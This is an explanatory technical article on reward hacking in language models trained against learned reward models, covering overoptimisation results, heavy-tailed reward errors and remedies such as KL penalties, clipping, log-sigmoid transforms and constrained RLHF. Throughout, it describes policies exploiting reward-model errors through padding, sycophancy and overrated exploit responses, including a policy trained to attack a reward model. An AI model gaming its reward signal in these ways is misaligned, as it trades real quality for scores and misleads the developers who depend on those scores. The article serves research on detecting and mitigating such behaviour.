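# Reward shaping, reward-model ensembles and causal reward models as remedies for reward hacking in language models

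## How reward models are trained and how they are exploited

Training a language model on large amounts of text makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so developers usually add a stage that pushes it towards answers people like. Asking people to judge every answer during that stage would cost far too much. Developers instead collect a limited set of judgements, from people or from another AI system, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, or use the reward model to pick the best of several candidate responses.

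The score that training pushes up is usually called the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the gold reward. The difference between the two for a given response is the reward error. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors while the gold reward stagnates or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists padding and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) among the typical results.

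### From comparisons to a score

The standard recipe became widely known through InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked outputs of the resulting models, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

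The data for the reward model consist of preference pairs: a prompt x, a response y⁺ that the judge preferred and a response y⁻ that the judge rejected. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a language model that could already do the task and added a final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y). To connect such numbers to choices, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

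P(y₂ preferred to y₁, given x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss on a pair is about 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other and about 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower, so confident mistakes dominate the total loss.

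Only the difference between two scores appears in this loss. If one reward model scores two answers to the same question 5 and 4, and another scores them −2 and −3, their losses are identical. More generally, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because it cancels in the subtraction. A score of 5 therefore doesn't show by itself whether an answer is good, and scores on different prompts have no common zero. This does little harm when a single reward model ranks answers to a single prompt, but it matters a good deal when someone caps the score or takes the lowest score from several models.

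The researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so part of what a reward model fits is noise. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on summaries and assistant dialogue, with 220 million to 3 billion parameters, predicted between 66% and 71% of held-out preferences. If preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, a reward model can also fit many of the labels by scoring length. Length is then a spurious feature, which means it correlates with preferred answers without making them better. The loss does not distinguish length from a real sign of quality when the two rise together.

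### Reinforcement learning against the score

In reinforcement learning the language model is called the policy. It starts as a copy of the reference policy, π₀, which is usually the model fine-tuned on example answers. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far π has moved: draw a response from π, take the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π₀, and average over many draws. The weight λ sets the price of moving, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model met in training. In practice the score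 arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

This objective has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to work out how much reward a given amount of KL divergence can buy:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ).

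The best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. With λ = 1, if one response scores 2 points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e², about 7. With λ = 0.5, the factor is e⁴, about 55. A reward error of 2 points has the same effect as 2 points of real quality. The constant C(x) again cancels because it affects every response to a prompt equally. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

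Nobody can list all possible responses and reweight them, so training approaches the solution through many small updates. The classic algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the response's tokens more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. PPO also limits how far one batch of responses can shift the policy. The expected reward comes from the critic, an additional network that predicts the eventual reward from the prompt and the text so far. The critic adds a lot of computation because it is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

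GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's score is adjusted by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the adjusted scores are roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training then makes the first two responses less likely and the last more likely. Because each adjusted score depends on the other responses in the group, practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

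### Best-of-N

The other common use of the score needs no further training of the language model. Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The cost moves to the moment of use, since every answer now takes N times as much writing. A larger N means stronger optimisation, and the same unit measures it. The KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the reference policy is at most

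log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. For N = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.83. The bound grows slowly: N = 1,000 gives about 5.9, and N = 60,000 only about 10.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence. Papers had quoted it as the exact value for years. The counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples are drawn, selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. For long answers, where the same text rarely comes up twice, the formula is close to the true divergence.

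Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N, though crude, came close to the highest proxy reward theoretically possible at each level of KL divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task, while PPO and GRPO fell clearly short. Because best-of-N selects answers by their proxy reward, it is also efficient at finding answers that the reward model overrates.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

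Measuring how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before quality drops would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

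The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it at first, flattened, and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves to the gold reward:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they erode. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the safe distance and the best attainable quality. The best-of-N form was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at N = 60,000.

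As reward models grew larger, β shrank smoothly, so the gold reward peaked higher. Training them on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance, whatever their size. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization against the reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, without raising the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods.

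The experiment is limited because its gold model is correct by definition, whereas human judges make mistakes that a policy can exploit. Its models also belong to the GPT-3 generation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, newer proxies and up to 8,192 samples per prompt, to measure how much additional preference data helps. The peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the fitted constants are ignored, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, makes the gain only about 40% larger. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns.

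Some newer reward models write a verdict on two answers, sometimes after reasoning, instead of returning a number. They can fail in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of such judges and rated the stories with a separate 32-billion-parameter gold judge. With one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a policy trained on the off-the-shelf version of the same judge had reached 542. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not reliably predict how good a policy it would train: a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy they were training.

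Their results are also evidence that decline is not automatic. With a judge that gave verdicts without reasoning, letting the model move further from the reference policy mostly raised the gold rating, with one slight reversal, and the loosest setting they tried gave the highest rating. But high gold ratings did not guarantee good stories. In one of the better-rated runs, 94% of the outputs opened with the same line.

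### Biases that remain, and where the remedies act

Biases are still easy to find in recent reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models, most of them near the top of the public rankings, and found errors tied to length, expressions of uncertainty, agreement with the user, an answer's position in a list, and resemblance to the style of particular language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language as candidate biases in another reward model. Some of the cues are already present in preference data. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that length, markdown headers and apologetic refusals help distinguish preferred from rejected answers in various categories of RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models. A reward model trained on similar pairs could learn to rely on the same cues.

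The remedies fall into three families. Reward shaping leaves the reward model unchanged and transforms its score, or adds a term to it, before the score is used in optimisation. Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, often lowering a response's score where the models disagree; related methods penalise responses unlike those in the training data. Causal reward modelling changes the preference data or the training loss, or edits the finished reward model, so that the score follows quality and stays the same when only a spurious feature changes.

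## How different kinds of reward error grow under optimisation

A reward model can be nearly right on average and still produce a very bad policy, because optimisation favours responses with high scores. Some of those responses score highly only because the reward model overrates them. The damage depends on whether the errors differ between reward models, whether they correlate with some common feature of responses, and how large the largest errors are.

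### Independent noise, shared error and rare overestimates

Independent noise differs between reward models, so two copies of the same model trained from different random starting points will disagree about some responses for reasons unrelated to quality. Averaging the scores of many copies reduces this noise. Similarly, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that aggregating preference data shrinks judges' individual deviations if those deviations are independent and average zero. A systematic shift in the judges' state, however, can survive aggregation, enter the reward model and change the policy.

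Shared error points in the same direction in several reward models. Spurious features are the obvious source, since training data in which longer answers win pushes every reward model to reward length. Missing comparisons are another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a prompt with two groups of candidate answers, such as step-by-step answers and direct ones, where judges compare answers only within a group. Adding any amount M to every score in one group and subtracting M from every score in the other leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the gap between the groups, and reward models built on the same pretrained model may well fill it in the same way.

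Rare overestimates are very large errors on responses that the reference policy almost never gives, so they hardly affect accuracy on a test set. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a reward model with low error on its data distribution can still lead to a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because optimisation changes which responses occur. Rare overestimates can also be shared, as when several reward models overrate the same odd string of tokens.

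### The exponential tilt

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how each kind of error grows. For a single prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

Let Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ), and define the candidate solution π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

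λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the best policy.

Now write the proxy reward as r = g + δ, where g is the gold reward and δ the reward error. The exponential splits into exp(g/λ) · exp(δ/λ). If π_g is the best policy for the gold reward and π_r the best policy for the proxy, then

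π_r(y) = π_g(y) · exp(δ(y)/λ) / A,

where A is the average of exp(δ/λ) under π_g. Proposition 3 of Monteiro Paes and colleagues turns this into an exact expression for the gold reward lost by training on the proxy. Their version is a covariance under the reference policy. An equivalent and shorter version uses π_g:

lost gold reward = −Cov(g, exp(δ/λ)) / A.

The loss occurs when the overrated responses are also the poor ones, and it depends on exp(error/λ). The weights grow exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the same of the loss in their summary of the result, but the loss levels off once the worst responses have nearly all the probability.

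If the error is independent of quality (a separate assumption from independence between reward models), the covariance is zero. At a given λ, the policy then reaches the same gold reward as one trained on the gold reward itself, but moves further from the reference policy in doing so. When g and δ are normally distributed with equal variance, the policy gets about 71% of the gold gain that training on the gold reward would give at the same KL divergence.

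Gao and colleagues derived a related formula. Among responses with proxy reward p, under the same normality assumptions, the expected gold reward is

E[g] + (p − E[g] − E[δ]) · Var(g)/(Var(g) + Var(δ)).

When quality and noise have equal variances, half of an unusually high score reflects real quality. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so this kind of noise cannot produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in their experiments. They attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

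Shared error from a spurious feature affects ordinary answers from the start. If half of the reference policy's answers are padded, and padding adds 1 point to the score without changing quality, the padded share rises to 73% at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 0.5 and 99% at λ = 0.2. Gold reward falls only if padded answers are worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the general case by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part. The spurious part contributes its own exponential factor, whose size depends on how the feature varies among answers of equal quality. The paper also constructs a two-outcome case where training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

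### A worked example

Consider a prompt with three types of answer. The exploits are rare, bad and badly overrated.

| Answers | Reference probability | Gold reward | Proxy reward | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Exploits | 0.001 | −3 | 6 | 9 |

This reward model looks excellent on answers from the reference policy, where its average error is 0.009 points and its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the gold reward.

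At λ = 1, the tilt gives ordinary answers a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9, good answers 0.099 × e² ≈ 0.732 and exploits 0.001 × e⁶ ≈ 0.403. Dividing by the total, 2.035, gives probabilities of about 44%, 36% and 20%. The expected gold reward is therefore about 2 × 0.36 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.12. The following table repeats this calculation for other settings, and its last column shows the result of using the gold reward instead of the proxy.

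| Policy | Good answers | Exploits | Expected proxy | Expected gold | Expected gold with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| λ = 2 | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| λ = 1 | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.91 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| λ = 0.5 | 3.2% | 96.3% | 5.84 | −2.82 | 1.71 |
| Best-of-16 | 79.9% | 1.6% | 1.69 | 1.55 | 1.62 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 4.53 | −1.16 | 2.00 |

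Mild optimisation helps because good answers gain more than exploits do. The tilt's gold reward peaks at about 0.44, near λ = 1.5. At smaller λ, exploits quickly dominate. Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the loss relative to a perfect reward model from 0.77 to 4.54.

Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever at least one appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ. The expected gold reward peaks at about 1.78 at N = 36, then falls towards −3 as N grows. Best-of-N does much better than the tilt here because it uses only the order of the scores. Raising the exploits' score from 6 to 600 would not change which response it picks, and it can make any response at most N times as likely as under the reference policy. The tilt at λ = 1 makes exploits almost 200 times as likely, even though its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 1.2, lower than best-of-16's 1.4.

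Actual training may take a long time to get near the tilt. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy-gradient training, which includes PPO and GRPO. Each response contributes to an update in proportion to its current probability, so errors on very improbable responses have little effect at first. The proof assumes a simplified policy and exact gradients, and it only covers responses whose starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The result offers no lasting protection against the exploits in the example, which would turn up about 8 times in the first 8,000 samples. Shang and colleagues also proved that some errors help. If a mediocre answer is more common than the best one, underrating the mediocre answer can keep the policy from getting stuck on it.

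Overrating a response is usually more harmful than underrating it. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that, in models that learn from rewards they generate themselves, overrating did much more damage than underrating when the total error was the same. The tilt may explain this, because an overrated response can take probability from all the others, while an underrated one can lose only the probability it had.

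### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

In the example, a large enough λ keeps the exploits rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that staying close to the reference policy does not always give this protection. The result depends on whether the proxy reward X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, exp(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x → ∞ for every s > 0.

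The proof constructs a policy that does badly. Pick a very high threshold T and raise the total probability of responses scoring above T to c/T, keeping their relative probabilities the same. These responses are still rare, but each scores more than T, so together they add roughly c or more to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/T) · log[(c/T)/P(X > T)].

For c = 10 and a heavy tail with P(X > T) = 1/T³, the divergence is about 0.15 at T = 1,000 and about 0.0003 at T = 1,000,000. With a lighter tail, P(X > T) = exp(−T), the divergence stays close to 10 however large T is. A heavy-tailed proxy therefore allows an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. In terms of the tilt, Z is infinite for every λ, so no best policy exists.

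Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. If the gold reward is light-tailed, the policy is no better than the reference policy, despite its enormous proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues called this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing.

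They also proved that lowering λ raises the gold reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit. Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors differ in much the same way when selection keeps every response above a score threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error.

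#### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were harder to classify. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. Such a small gain for so much divergence is evidence against heavy tails in Starling, but the evidence is limited because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences and measured total scores, which reflect the errors only indirectly.

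Light-tailed errors alone do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors depend on response quality. In their simple example, gold reward follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every quality level. The error is noisy for responses with gold reward between −1 and 1, and absent elsewhere. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then drives the expected gold reward back to zero, its average before selection, because only these middling responses have errors large enough to produce the highest proxy rewards.

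Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked through this dependence more generally. For normally distributed g and δ, both with mean zero, the expected gold reward at high proxy scores changes in proportion to

(Var(g) + Cov(g, δ)) / (Var(g) + Var(δ) + 2Cov(g, δ)).

They concluded that light-tailed errors stay benign, but they assumed that the gold reward varies more than the error. Without that assumption, raising the proxy reward can lower the gold reward. With variances of 1 for the gold reward and 4 for the error, and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers the gold reward by a quarter of a point. In their heavy-tailed case, where large errors fall on poor responses, selection pushes the gold reward to its minimum. Light tails alone therefore don't make a KL penalty safe, because the outcome also depends on which responses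 the reward model overrates.

More recent evidence suggests that a reward model's scores can become heavy-tailed when a policy is trained to attack it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that the scores of common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, passing the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier, and a second reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. The second model was older and smaller, so its ratings are a rough guide to quality.

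In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores far more extreme. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. The gold reward mostly levelled off when they replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that more heavily penalises large increases in the probability of individual responses. Part of this stability may come from a stronger penalty overall, because they kept the penalty's weight fixed and the Rényi divergences they used are never smaller than KL divergence.

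The result also depends on the shape of the penalty. A KL penalty makes a response's weight rise exponentially with its score, while a penalty based on Rényi divergence of order 2, which is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, makes it rise linearly above some threshold score. With a threshold of 0 in the three-answer example, the multipliers are 0, 2 and 6. Good answers get 97% of the probability, exploits get 3%, and the expected gold reward is 1.85. Raising the threshold towards 2 still shifts all the probability to the exploits.

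### What each remedy assumes

Every remedy assumes something about where the reward errors lie. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes one such assumption explicit for the chi-squared penalty. It proves a minimum gain in gold reward that depends on how well the proxy correlates with gold reward under the reference policy and on how far the new policy has moved from that policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that a chi-squared penalty can offset the extra estimation error caused by moving away from the reference policy, which is the reason to prefer it to KL. Bounding the score rules out heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can distort the goal when true rewards are heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading shares.

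Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging an ensemble recovers the gold-trained policy only if the reward models' errors average out to zero. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement are all limits or approximations of one formula, which makes their assumptions easier to compare. Removing a spurious feature carries a different risk, because optimisation can shift to other features that correlate with it, as Lamparth and colleagues found.

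| Remedy | Error it targets | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Errors far from the reference policy | Errors are light-tailed and do not favour poor responses | A few rare responses have enormous scores, or common errors favour poor answers |
| Chi-squared or Rényi penalty | Rare overestimates | The proxy tracks quality well on the reference policy's responses | The reference policy already gives overrated responses often |
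| Capping or compressing the score | Rare overestimates | Very high scores carry little extra information about quality | Exploits score within the normal range, or real quality has extreme values |
| Averaging an ensemble | Independent noise | Errors cancel across reward models | The reward models share an error |
| Lowest score or disagreement penalty | Overestimates by some of the models | At least one model scores the bad response low | All the models overrate the same response |
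| Making the score ignore a spurious feature | Shared error | The feature can be separated from quality | Optimisation moves to a correlated feature |

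## Reshaping the reward score: bounds, centring and saturation

Researchers used reward shaping before language models existed, in tasks where an agent might act for a long time before earning any reward. Small extra rewards along the way can speed up learning, but the agent may then pursue them and neglect the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment that rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

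Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. They proved that the best policies after this change are exactly the best policies before it. On the bicycle, riding away would now cost as much as riding closer earns, so a circle would gain nothing. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment.

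For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. The added terms then cancel, leaving the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. With γ = 1 the theorem requires the final potential to be zero, so the total is −Φ(x). This is the same for every response to the prompt, so it is another constant C(x) and does not affect the best policy. Potential-based shaping can help training credit the right tokens, but it cannot correct a wrong reward, because a best policy that exploits the proxy reward is still the best policy after shaping.

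Reward shaping meant to prevent reward hacking deliberately changes the optimal policy, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Whether the new policy is better depends on where the reward errors lie. Some developers add separate rewards for length, format or progress through a problem, but Yang and colleagues warn that each addition gives the policy something new to exploit. Most of the methods below only transform the score the reward model already gives.

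### Clipping and linear rescaling

The simplest way to reshape the score is to clip it, replacing every score above a cap with the cap. In the three-answer example, ordinary answers, good answers and exploits have proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 6. A cap of 2 gives good answers and exploits the same score, so the ratio of exploits to good answers stays at its starting value of 1 to 99. As λ approaches 0, the expected gold reward approaches 1.95. With a cap of 3, exploits still score 1 point more than good answers, and the expected gold reward is about −1.0 at λ = 0.2.

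Clipping therefore works well if someone knows where the reward model stops being reliable. A single cap for all prompts is hard to justify, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the constant C(x), which can differ between prompts. A cap that affects only the exploits on one prompt may give every answer to another prompt the same score.

Clipping can also set a minimum reward. *LongR* (2026) trains models to reason over long documents with a reward that cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Raising every reward below −1 to −1 improved an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the LongBench v2 test from 36.23 to 36.98, with small gains on all five subsets. This single comparison is weak evidence that the extreme negative rewards did not help training.

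Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, while standard-deviation scaling, which GRPO uses, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both are linear, so with fixed constants they only change the effective λ. The rescaled reward leads to the same set of policies as the raw one, and the best gold reward in the three-answer example stays at 0.44. Rescaling can still help in practice by keeping updates at a steady size.

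The constants often vary. GRPO's differ from one prompt to the next, which changes how much each prompt influences training. With min-max scaling, one extreme score can squeeze the others together. For example, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 20 become 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 1.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transform from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. The aim is then a policy that writes as the reference policy would if it kept only good responses:

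π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/λ).

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty has exp(u/λ) in place of the last factor, where u is the reward used in training. The two match if u = log P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of beating the reference response is σ(r − r_ref), which gives

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Centring subtracts r_ref, which removes the unknown constant C(x) before the curve is applied. u rises almost one for one with the raw score far below the reference and levels off towards zero above it. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, then with λ = 1 the raw reward multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by 10, although few people could tell the two apart. The log-sigmoid multiplies it by 1.01.

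The same argument also applies to combining several goals. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness. If judgements of the two are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good on both counts is the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the transformed rewards. Adding the transformed rewards therefore works like a logical AND. For example, one response might beat its reference with a probability of 90% on each property, while another does so with a probability of 45% on one and 99% on the other. The sums of their raw rewards are almost identical, but the sum of transformed rewards is higher for the first response, because its probability of being good on both properties is about 1.8 times as high (0.81 against 0.4455).

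Wang and colleagues tested this with 220-million-parameter reward models and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy, trained with PPO. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of scores from the starting model. For harmlessness, they set it using variations on "I can't answer that". At every KL divergence, the transformed reward won more comparisons than the raw one, both with a larger reward model as judge and with a prompted PaLM 2 model. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared their errors, though the PaLM 2 judge's agreement makes that less worrying. Policies trained on the transformed reward also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two habits that the raw reward encouraged.

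Using only the centring half of the transform made no difference to the results, as the theory predicts, because the constant it subtracts cancels out. Using only the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw reward, because a fixed reference of zero can be far too low for one prompt and far too high for another.

### Stopping at a target

Another approach keeps the score as it is and stops raising it at a chosen level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this level the proxy point: the value of the proxy reward beyond which further increases lower the gold reward. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model fitted to human judgements.)

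GPT-2 was trained to continue everyday conversations using two scores. One measured how closely the wording matched a real reply, and the other whether the intent matched, such as whether both were questions. The gold reward was an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity. Raising either score alone made the gold reward rise and then fall. Because the scores were correlated, the best pair of targets differed from the two separate proxy points, the values at which the gold reward peaked when each score was raised alone.

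Their most successful method stays as close to the reference policy as possible while holding each score at its target. During training, each score has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that rises while the score is below its target and falls, if necessary below zero, once the score exceeds it. This method ended with a higher gold reward than ordinary PPO and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

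With one reward model, such a constraint only chooses λ automatically. The policy that reaches a given average proxy reward with the smallest KL divergence is exactly the exponential tilt for some λ, so the policy stays on the same curve. In the three-answer example, the best target is an average proxy reward of about 0.81, which gives the same peak gold reward of 0.44. A policy can also meet an average target by mixing ordinary answers with a few exploits. The method is more useful with several scores, where it replaces guesswork about how to weight them.

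It also needs some access to the gold reward, if only to find the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the number of training runs by searching for the targets within a single run, but they still had to query the gold measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with a learned reward model, and again found the proxy point by training policies without a KL penalty and plotting their gold scores. Theoretical work has made more progress on the training itself. Standard guarantees apply only to the average of the policies visited during training, while *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) analyses a method whose final policy converges.

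### Preference as Reward

Finding a target requires gold judgements, and the log-sigmoid still has no lower limit. Preference as Reward, or PAR, avoids both problems. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a paper last revised in November 2026, argue that a shaped reward should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then gradually level off. Their formula is

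r_PAR = σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward model's score for a response that the reference policy wrote to the same prompt. By default they draw ten such responses and average the ten results.

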